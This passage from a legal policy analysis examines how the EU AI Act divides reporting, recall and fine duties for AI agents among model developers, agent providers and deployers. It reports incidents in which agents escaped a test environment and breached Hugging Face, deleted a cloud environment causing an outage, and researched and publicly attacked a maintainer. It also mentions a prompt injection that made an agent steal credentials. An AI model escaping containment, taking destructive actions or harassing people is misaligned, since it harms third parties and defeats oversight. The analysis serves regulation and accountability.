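This compromise works reasonably well for risk assessment, because the AI Office can examine the provider's records after release, but it works badly for incident reports. Five days after a breach, the developer may not know whether it will ever sell the model, so a reporting deadline can't sensibly depend on that decision. The compromise would also exempt a model found too dangerous to release, which is probably the kind the AI Office would most want to hear about.

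Article 2(8)'s exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment, carried out to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. OpenAI had planned a test inside an isolated environment. To rely on this limit, the Commission would have to argue that the test became a real-world one when the agents got out and reached Hugging Face's servers, which would stretch a definition written for planned trials.

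Article 2(6) contains a narrower exemption for models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. OpenAI has described the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach as an internal research model that it never released, according to The Next Web. Even so, OpenAI would struggle to rely on this exemption if it used the model to develop commercial products or meant to turn the model into one.

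Much of this argument may be unnecessary in the Hugging Face case, because one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance points out. Testing a released model isn't testing "prior to" its placing on the market. If GPT-5.6 Sol contributed to the breach, OpenAI had a duty to report that contribution, whatever the status of the other model.

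OpenAI could argue that it had never sold the version it tested, which lacked the usual safety filters. This argument is weaker under the Code, which generally treats versions with different safeguards as one model when a provider assesses systemic risk. OpenAI signed the Code, though a voluntary code can't widen the scope of the Act. OpenAI could also argue that the unreleased model did nearly all the damage. That would matter for the size of a fine, but the Code requires a report if the signatory's model is involved, even indirectly.

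Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. This seems a better conclusion than saying such incidents are always or never reportable. If OpenAI had run the same test with only the unreleased model, the Commission would have needed its lifecycle argument to demand a report. Whether Anthropic had to report also depends largely on whether the Claude models involved were already on sale in the EU when they hacked the three companies.

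The RubyGems incident is a harder case for the Commission. OpenAI says it is still investigating what its agents did during training, and training a model is close to the core of what Article 2(8) exempts. The Commission may therefore prefer to base its case on something other than the missing report. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the summer's incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That would fit the word "development" in Article 55(1)(b). The Commission might also use the duty to secure the model and its infrastructure, at least for models already on the market.

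Oddly, the exemption could give the developer a clearer duty to report an incident in the start-up's tests than one in its own. Suppose the start-up tests a new version of its browsing and coding agent in its own office and the agent breaks into a neighbour's network. The developer's duty to report clearly covers the rented model, because that model is already on the market. The developer's lawyers could argue that the Act didn't apply if its next model did the same thing in its own laboratory.

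### Agents outside the model developer's control

In the laboratory incidents, the company that made the model was also running the agent, so it is the obvious candidate to report them. In two other incidents, someone other than the model's maker was running the agent.

In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had contributed to a 13-hour interruption of an Amazon cloud service in mid-December 2025. Amazon's engineers had allowed the agent to make changes, and it decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend, in one of its 39 regions. According to the *Financial Times*, that region was in mainland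 China.

Kiro ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude models, so Amazon was in the start-up's position. Amazon both provided the agent and used it in its own business. It also makes its own models and has signed the Code, but that doesn't make it the provider of Claude.

Amazon would not have had to report the incident under the Act. Kiro wasn't a high-risk system, and Article 73 doesn't yet apply in practice. Even if it did, providers report to the authority of the EU country where the incident happened, and this one happened in China. Amazon's reply doesn't change this, because whether the agent or the engineer made the mistake affects what caused the harm, but not whether the system is high-risk.

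Only Anthropic could have had a duty to report, because Article 55(1)(c) already applied to models with systemic risk in December 2025. That duty covers only serious incidents. Businesses couldn't see their cloud bills for 13 hours, which was inconvenient but not a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, so Anthropic almost certainly didn't have to report it either.

The reporting duties would have been different if the agent had permanently destroyed the systems of a German hospital group. Anthropic would have had to report within two days of learning that Claude was involved. It might not have learned this quickly, because Amazon runs Claude on its own cloud and Anthropic doesn't normally see the traffic there. Amazon would have known almost at once, but it would have had no duty to report as the provider of Kiro. It would probably have had to notify a cybersecurity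 authority under NIS2, the EU's directive on network security, which covers large cloud providers. That authority would have wanted to know about the outage, but might have had little interest in why the agent deleted the systems.

The second incident did no technical damage. In February 2026, an agent submitted code to Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a free program that lets people give a model access to their computer and online accounts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, rejected the code. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity.

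The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment. According to Shambaugh, the operator had switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

Probably no one had to report this incident. OpenClaw's developers release free and open-source software, which the Act largely exempts unless it is high-risk or falls under the bans or the transparency duties. The operator seems to have run the agent as a private hobby, so they probably weren't a deployer. A regulator might argue that the operator became a system provider by setting up the agent and putting it into service for their own use. But the agent wasn't high-risk, so even a provider would have had no duty to report the incident.

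That leaves the companies that made the models. A hostile blog post might in some cases break data protection law or seriously harm its target's mental health, but it isn't clear that anything Shambaugh described did either. Even if it had, each company would first have had to discover that its model had written or planned part of the post. One model might have researched Shambaugh's past and another written the accusations, in which case neither company would have seen what the other's model did.

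The operator knew which models the agent used and could have linked the post to them in minutes. The Act instead places the reporting duty on the model providers, which might have needed weeks to make that link, if they could make it at all. The duty would still have fallen on them if a start-up had been running the agent as a commercial service, because that service wouldn't have been high-risk either.

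### Recall, withdrawal and fines

The Commission has broad powers over a model provider once it has established a problem. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) lists powers to request documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict a model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. The AI Office may first open a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

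These powers work best against models that people can buy. The Commission could ask OpenAI to withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol, but it can't withdraw an internal research model that was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers can also claim to have fixed the problem or replaced the model. Pandit suggested clarifying what safeguards regulators could require, potentially including limits on internet access until a provider has dealt with its safety problems. For agents that repeatedly escape their test environments, such limits seem more useful than recalling a model that has already been replaced.

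The AI Office must also be able to examine what a provider tells it. According to The Next Web, the unit responsible for these powers had 36 people when the powers took effect. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, believes the legal powers are sufficient but told Soares that the AI Office needs political backing, resources and technical expertise.

Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches its duties, gives misleading answers, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a measure under Article 93.

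The timing of the incidents may partly protect the companies. OpenAI's duties as a model provider applied in May and July 2026, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August, and it would be difficult to punish a company for conduct that had ended before then. However, a company that should have reported an incident in May and still hadn't in September was arguably in breach throughout. That gives the Commission a reason to care about RubyGems, even though the Hugging Face breach was more serious.

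National authorities have different powers over the provider of a system. They can request documents, evaluate the product and impose fines, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) summarises, and they can order a provider to correct its agent or take it off the market. But they normally have to find that the system breaks the Act. If the start-up's coding agent broke into other companies' computers every week, the French authority might have trouble identifying a provision it had breached, because the Act doesn't require an agent outside the high-risk category to be secure. The police and the victims' lawyers would have more legal grounds to act.

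The start-up also faces much smaller fines. Under Article 99, the usual maximum is again €15 million or 3% of turnover, but for small companies the lower figure applies. A start-up with a turnover of €4 million could pay at most €120,000. Breaking one of the bans in Article 5 raises the limits to €35 million or 7%, so the same start-up could pay at most €280,000.

The fine for failing to report an incident under Article 73, once that duty takes effect, is somewhat uncertain. Latham & Watkins puts the maximum at €15 million or 3% of turnover. But Article 99(4), which sets that maximum for national cases, lists the provisions it covers, and Article 73 isn't among them. A national authority could still impose the fine indirectly, because providers of high-risk systems must have a procedure for reporting incidents as part of their quality management, and that duty is on the list. If the start-up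 had a good procedure and ignored it, the penalty might depend on national law.

A measure against a model can also affect many more businesses than a measure against one agent. If France bans the start-up's agent, the developer can keep selling the model and its own agent. If the Commission has the model withdrawn because of something that happened in the developer's laboratory, every agent in Europe that relies on it must switch to another model or stop working. The start-up would lose its product despite doing nothing wrong. Its best protection would be a second model that it has already tested and a contract that requires the developer to warn it.

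## Criticisms of the division and proposals to change it

The start-up could lose its product because of an accident in the developer's laboratory, yet the Act leaves the start-up's own choices about tools and passwords largely unregulated. Gardhouse and colleagues think mismatches like this come from the structure of the Act. They accept that the Act applies to agents but argue that it fits them badly.

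### Risks that appear only in use

Gardhouse and colleagues object that the Act attaches its duties to "artifacts" (models and systems) and sorts them into categories largely in advance. The Act classifies a system as high-risk mainly by its intended purpose, and a model as having systemic risk mainly by its training compute. But the danger an agent poses depends heavily on its tools, its permissions and where it is used, all of which can change within hours.

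The criticism is correct for the start-up's checkout agent. If the start-up gives the agent the passwords to the retailer's cloud account, the agent can delete the shop's database, but neither company moves into a stricter category under the Act.

This criticism is less convincing for products already in one of the stricter categories. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage risks in a "continuous iterative process" throughout the system's life, and Article 55 covers risks from a model's use as well as its development. Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. They think this leaves out harms that emerge unexpectedly in the real world. It is hard to see how a law could do much better, since a company can't design against harms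 it couldn't foresee. The test for whether a product falls into a stricter category is the more serious weakness.

That test is also hard to apply. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. The study dates from March 2023, before the Act was final, and the Commission's draft guidelines have probably resolved some of those cases since.

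California and New York avoid part of this problem by making the heaviest duties depend on what kind of company develops the AI. Gardhouse and colleagues note that these laws cover only large developers and may miss very capable agents from small companies. A similar European law would cover the developer in the running example but not the start-up.

### Who has to prevent misuse

Attackers can run their own agents or hijack someone else's, and Gardhouse and colleagues give an example of each. A group probably backed by the Chinese state reportedly used agents built on Claude for cyber-espionage. In the other case, hidden instructions on a website made Google's coding agent Antigravity steal a user's credentials and code.

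In their shorter article, Gardhouse and Oueslati write that only model providers must address misuse, while agent providers merely have general cybersecurity duties. This is too simple, and they are more careful in their longer article. Under Article 9(2)(b), the provider of a high-risk system must assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. Before selling its hiring agent, for example, the start-up would have to consider that a recruiter might use it to search applicants' social media for signs of pregnancy. The new ban on non-consensual intimate images also requires safeguards against misuse, whether or not the system is high-risk.

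Gardhouse and Oueslati also object that Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to resist attacks, lists familiar threats such as data poisoning but not prompt injection. But the article's general rule covers any attempt by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's use or outputs by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The list also includes inputs designed to make the model "make a mistake", which fairly describes hidden instructions on a web page.

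The longer article argues more convincingly that neither Article 15 nor the usual safeguards deal well with attacks made up of many harmless-looking steps. For example, a hijacked AI financial adviser could give sensible answers in every conversation while slowly steering its user towards a bad decision, and a filter that checks one answer at a time would miss it.

The shorter article overstates the seller's duties for an agent that isn't high-risk, because the AI Act doesn't impose even general cybersecurity duties on that seller. The seller only has to consider misuse that falls under one of the Act's bans.

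### Too many hands

Gardhouse and colleagues also describe a "many-hands problem", in which several companies shape what an agent does and none has a complete view of the risks or full responsibility for them. The Act gives the main responsibility for a high-risk system to its provider, but that company may know too little about the model. For other agents, the Act often assigns this responsibility to no one.

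Tool suppliers are perhaps the hardest case. The start-up might rent its agent's browser from a third company, which stores the retailer's passwords carelessly. That company provides neither a general-purpose model nor an AI system, so it falls outside the Act's main roles. If an agent is high-risk, Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between its provider and the tool supplier. The checkout agent is not high-risk, so the start-up has to rely on an ordinary contract and on other laws, such as data protection law.

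Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act also requires too little of deployers. In their view, a provider has to design or specify ways for people to oversee a high-risk system, but the deployer doesn't have to implement them. This seems a little too pessimistic, because Article 26 requires deployers to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to follow the provider's instructions. If the start-up's instructions require the retailer to review fifty rejected applications every week, a retailer that never reviews any is probably breaking that rule. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the duty extends to complex oversight mechanisms, so the start-up would be wise to make its instructions specific.

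Some critics suggest that a single body, such as the AI Office, collect more of the information the Act already produces, and that regulators get a continuing view of how agents behave. They also want lawmakers to look at contract law, tort law and financial regulation, which already govern many of the settings where agents work. They don't draft new duties for agent providers.

### The Future Society's division of labour

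The Future Society, a non-profit where both Gardhouse and Oueslati work, published a more constructive scheme in June 2025. Its report, *Ahead of the Curve*, by Amin Oueslati and Robin Staes-Polet, sorts measures for governing agents into four groups: risk assessment, transparency tools, technical controls and human oversight. It divides the work among model providers, system providers and deployers according to their expertise, resources and access to information.

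In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk on a draft of the report, Staes-Polet (2025) used risk identification as an example. The model provider maps the general ways harm could occur. The scenarios become more specific further along the chain, and the deployer's work is closer to filling in a form.

For the checkout agent, the developer would record that outsiders can hijack agents that browse the web. The start-up would work out that hidden text on a supplier's page could make its agent send a database password to a stranger. The retailer would record which databases the agent can open and who approves its changes.

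The scheme uses what each company knows best. But for the checkout agent, the Act requires only the developer's step, and only so far as the risk is systemic. Article 9 also requires the start-up's step if the agent is high-risk. For most agents, then, part of the scheme describes the law, and the rest is good advice that companies are free to ignore.

A form may also be too little to require of the deployer, since the retailer decides whether the agent gets the password to the live database. Gardhouse and colleagues, including Oueslati, call the light demands on deployers "concerning" because deployers may have the greatest ability to control an agent in use. But a shop with twenty employees won't produce a serious analysis of prompt injection. A short form with good questions, written by the start-up, may be the most it can manage.

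Staes-Polet still places particular responsibility on model providers because they have the most money and technical expertise. This responsibility includes thinking about agents that other people build on their models, such as the early open-source agent AutoGPT.

### Agents from different companies

All of these proposals become harder to apply when two agents interact. The retailer's purchasing agent might negotiate with a wholesaler's sales agent that runs on a different model, and each might have behaved well in its own tests. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* focuses on this situation. Maartje Nugteren wrote the brief as a policy fellow at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and works on Microsoft AI's responsible AI team.

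Nugteren cites an experiment from *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B each produced vulnerable software in under 3% of cases when researchers used them alone, but in 43% when researchers combined them. The experiment shows that testing models separately can miss a serious risk. Because it concerns people who combine models on purpose, it doesn't show how often two agents would cause harm by accident.

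The Flash Crash of 2010 is a better example of an accident. One sell order set off a chain reaction among automated trading programs that temporarily wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value, although no single program malfunctioned.

Nugteren would divide the work according to what each company knows. Model providers would document what they know about how their models behave with other agents, and state where they haven't tested this. System providers and deployers would be mainly responsible for testing, because they know where the agent will work. They couldn't test it with every other agent, but they could try typical situations, such as conflicting instructions or another agent with different aims. The start-up might test its purchasing agent against a simulated wholesaler that lies about its stock.

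This would give the start-up more of the testing than *Ahead of the Curve* seems to. However, Nugteren focuses mainly on high-risk systems, which don't include an agent that buys lamps for a shop. The brief warns that many ordinary agents have minimal requirements and may together create risks that no provider has to assess.

Most of the nine recommendations are for public bodies. The Commission would ask for tests of interactions where companies can expect their agents to meet other agents. Standards bodies would develop verifiable identifiers for agents and common rules for logs. The AI Office would help companies investigate incidents together and accept reports from researchers, users and civil society.

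There is good evidence that better logs are needed. Nugteren cites a 2025 study in which the best AI method identified the agent responsible for a failed task only 53.5% of the time, and the exact step only 14.2% of the time. Human experts with the complete logs needed more than 30 hours to label the failures and were unsure about 15–30% of them. The experts would presumably do worse if the retailer had half of the record and the wholesaler had the other half.

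A channel for outside reports would also have been useful in 2026, when independent researchers uncovered two of OpenAI's incidents. People can already complain to national authorities under the Act, but only if they have grounds to think that someone has broken it. A researcher who notices two companies' agents behaving strangely together may not know whether that is illegal.

Nugteren accepts that other laws should handle some of these problems. If purchasing agents learn to keep prices high, competition law is the obvious tool. Such collusion does not require a new kind of AI agent. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, where pricing algorithms learned to collude and raised margins.

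### Reasons to keep the division

The European Commission considers the Act's existing definitions "sufficient to cover AI agents". This is probably right, but it doesn't address the critics' complaint, which is about what the Act requires once an agent is covered. The Commission says it will consider strategies for the risks of agents "if need be".

The history of the Act provides a better defence. According to CFG's *EU AI Act*, lawmakers noticed that products such as ChatGPT don't have one intended purpose, and after intense debate they decided to regulate general-purpose AI at the model level. A general agent has the same problem, because the start-up can't list everything its customers will ask for. But somebody can test the model before any customer asks for anything.

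That is a good reason to have Article 55, but it doesn't explain why the Act largely ignores scaffolding. The start-up's list of tools and permissions also exists before it has any customers, so someone could test those too.

The principle of control, one of the four that Teichmann uses to justify the division, comes from product safety law, which gives manufacturers the main duties because they control the design. Human oversight belongs further down the supply chain, because the developer can't make sure that anyone is watching the system where it is used. The same reasoning explains the lighter rules for open models. Once a developer has released the parameters and lost control of them, the burden shifts to whoever deploys the model.

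Under this division, the burden may fall on no one. A company that downloads an open model and builds a coding agent takes over control of how people use it, but the AI Act gives that company hardly any corresponding duties unless the agent is high-risk.

Supporters of the present rules can also point out that other laws fill part of the gap. Besides data protection law, Nannini and colleagues list the EU's rules on confidential communications, which apply when an agent reads somebody's emails or browser data. Another general duty in the AI Act could easily repeat work a company already does. But none of these laws covers whether an agent does what its owner asked.

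Lawmakers could have changed the division in 2026 but mostly kept it. The European Commission wanted the AI Office to supervise more agents, to reduce fragmentation for companies that develop both the model and the system. That change did little for a start-up that builds its agent on another company's model.

### What industry says

Trade bodies have said more about clarifying the existing duties than about adding to them. *AI Refill* (2025), a policy update from the software trade association BSA, still treated who is responsible for what in the value chain as an open question nearly a year after the Act was adopted.

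In *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, AAIF, an industry foundation for agent software, tells companies that using a compliant model doesn't remove their own duties, which depend on the agent's intended use. It advises them to map what the agent can do and access, and then build controls and record-keeping into the product. If an agent issues a refund, for example, the company may later have to explain which model ran, what data it used, which policy allowed the payment and who could have stopped it.

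This is sensible advice, but the AI Act doesn't require most of those records for an ordinary refund. AAIF is in effect recommending that companies voluntarily keep records that critics want the law to require.

Amazon's response to the Kiro incident suggests another industry view, that responsibility lies with whoever sets an agent's permissions. Amazon blamed the incident on misconfigured access controls. It had set the permissions itself in that case, but a provider could make the same argument to a customer who buys its agent.

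A start-up that builds agents would presumably like more information from its model supplier and no new duties of its own. A model developer might welcome duties for its customers, who would then take over some of the work of monitoring for misuse. But most large model developers also sell agents, so those duties would apply to them too.

### What each remedy would change

The proposals differ a good deal in what they would mean for the two sellers.

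| Remedy | For the start-up | For the developer | New legislation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical standards that address agents | A recognised way to comply if it sells the hiring agent; no change for the checkout agent | The same for its own agents, plus more requests for evidence about the model | No |
| AI Office guidance on foreseeable integration | No new duty, but perhaps more questions about its tools | Clearer and probably broader testing of its models | No |
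| Guidance on interacting agents | Tests with other agents, mainly for high-risk products | Documentation of how the model behaves with other agents, and of what it hasn't tested | No, if it only explains existing duties |
| More uses in the high-risk list | The whole of Chapter III if it sells for a newly listed use | The same if it sells for that use | No, within the eight existing areas |
| Basic duties for every agent provider | New work on tools, security and incidents | The same work for its own agents | Yes |

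Gardhouse and Oueslati want the standards for high-risk systems to address agents explicitly by explaining how a person can oversee an agent that works alone, how to manage data that the agent collects while it runs, and what accuracy means for tasks with no single right answer. For instance, an agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, so its provider can't measure accuracy just by counting correct decisions. A hiring agent that picks twelve people from 800 has much the same problem.

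The start-up might also learn from a good standard that its agent can't comply. According to Nannini and colleagues, a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that its provider can't trace. They propose that providers keep versions of the agent's tools, replay its memory and automatically compare its behaviour with what they originally assessed. The start-up can do this for its scaffolding, but when the rented model changes, it can only test how the agent then behaves.

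Gardhouse and colleagues note that the members of the European committee writing the standards come largely from industry, and that the relevant standard describes ways to measure accuracy without setting a minimum level. If the committee fails to deliver the standards, the Commission can issue binding specifications instead.

Guidance on foreseeable integration would be quicker, because Article 55 already applies and the AI Office only has to explain it. The main open question is how hard a developer must look for unusual agents among its customers. A strict requirement would help the start-up, because the developer would test its next model with tools more like the start-up's. The developer might also restrict some of those tools.

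Writing this guidance and checking whether developers follow it requires staff. The experts who led the drafting of the Code recommended 100 staff for the unit that enforces the rules on models, nearly three times as many as it had in August. Gardhouse and colleagues put base pay for senior technical staff at the AI Office at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute, and AI companies pay far more than either.

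Nugteren also asks the Commission to consider adding sufficiently autonomous agents to the high-risk list through a delegated act, which the Commission can adopt itself unless Parliament or the Council objects. The brief discusses the "Risk Jump", an idea from Yousefi and colleagues (2025) that would make a highly autonomous system high-risk whatever its field. Nugteren would refine this by looking at whether the agent starts tasks on its own and how sensitive its tools are, distinguishing, for example, an agent that only queries a search engine from one that can move money.

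Article 7 lets the Commission add high-risk uses only within the eight areas that Annex III already covers. The Commission could add another kind of employment tool, but it couldn't make an agent high-risk just for being autonomous. That would take an amendment by Parliament and the Council. Such an amendment would also apply all of Chapter III to an agent that repairs checkout pages, which seems excessive for a small company.

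A lighter amendment could require every agent provider to list the agent's tools and permissions, test it against hijacking, give the customer a way to stop it, keep basic logs and tell the model's developer about serious incidents. Careful providers already do much of this. Reporting incidents to the developer would be particularly useful, because the developer often has no other way to find out what went wrong.

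Lawmakers would first have to define "agent". Companies could design their products to avoid a narrow definition, while a broad one would cover every chatbot that can search the web. It might be better to base the duty on what the product can do, such as change a customer's files, accounts or website without approval. Lawmakers would also have to be willing to add regulation shortly after passing an Omnibus meant to simplify the Act. The Omnibus took eight months from proposal to entry into force, even with a pressing deadline, so new duties for agents are unlikely to apply before the high-risk rules do in December 2027.
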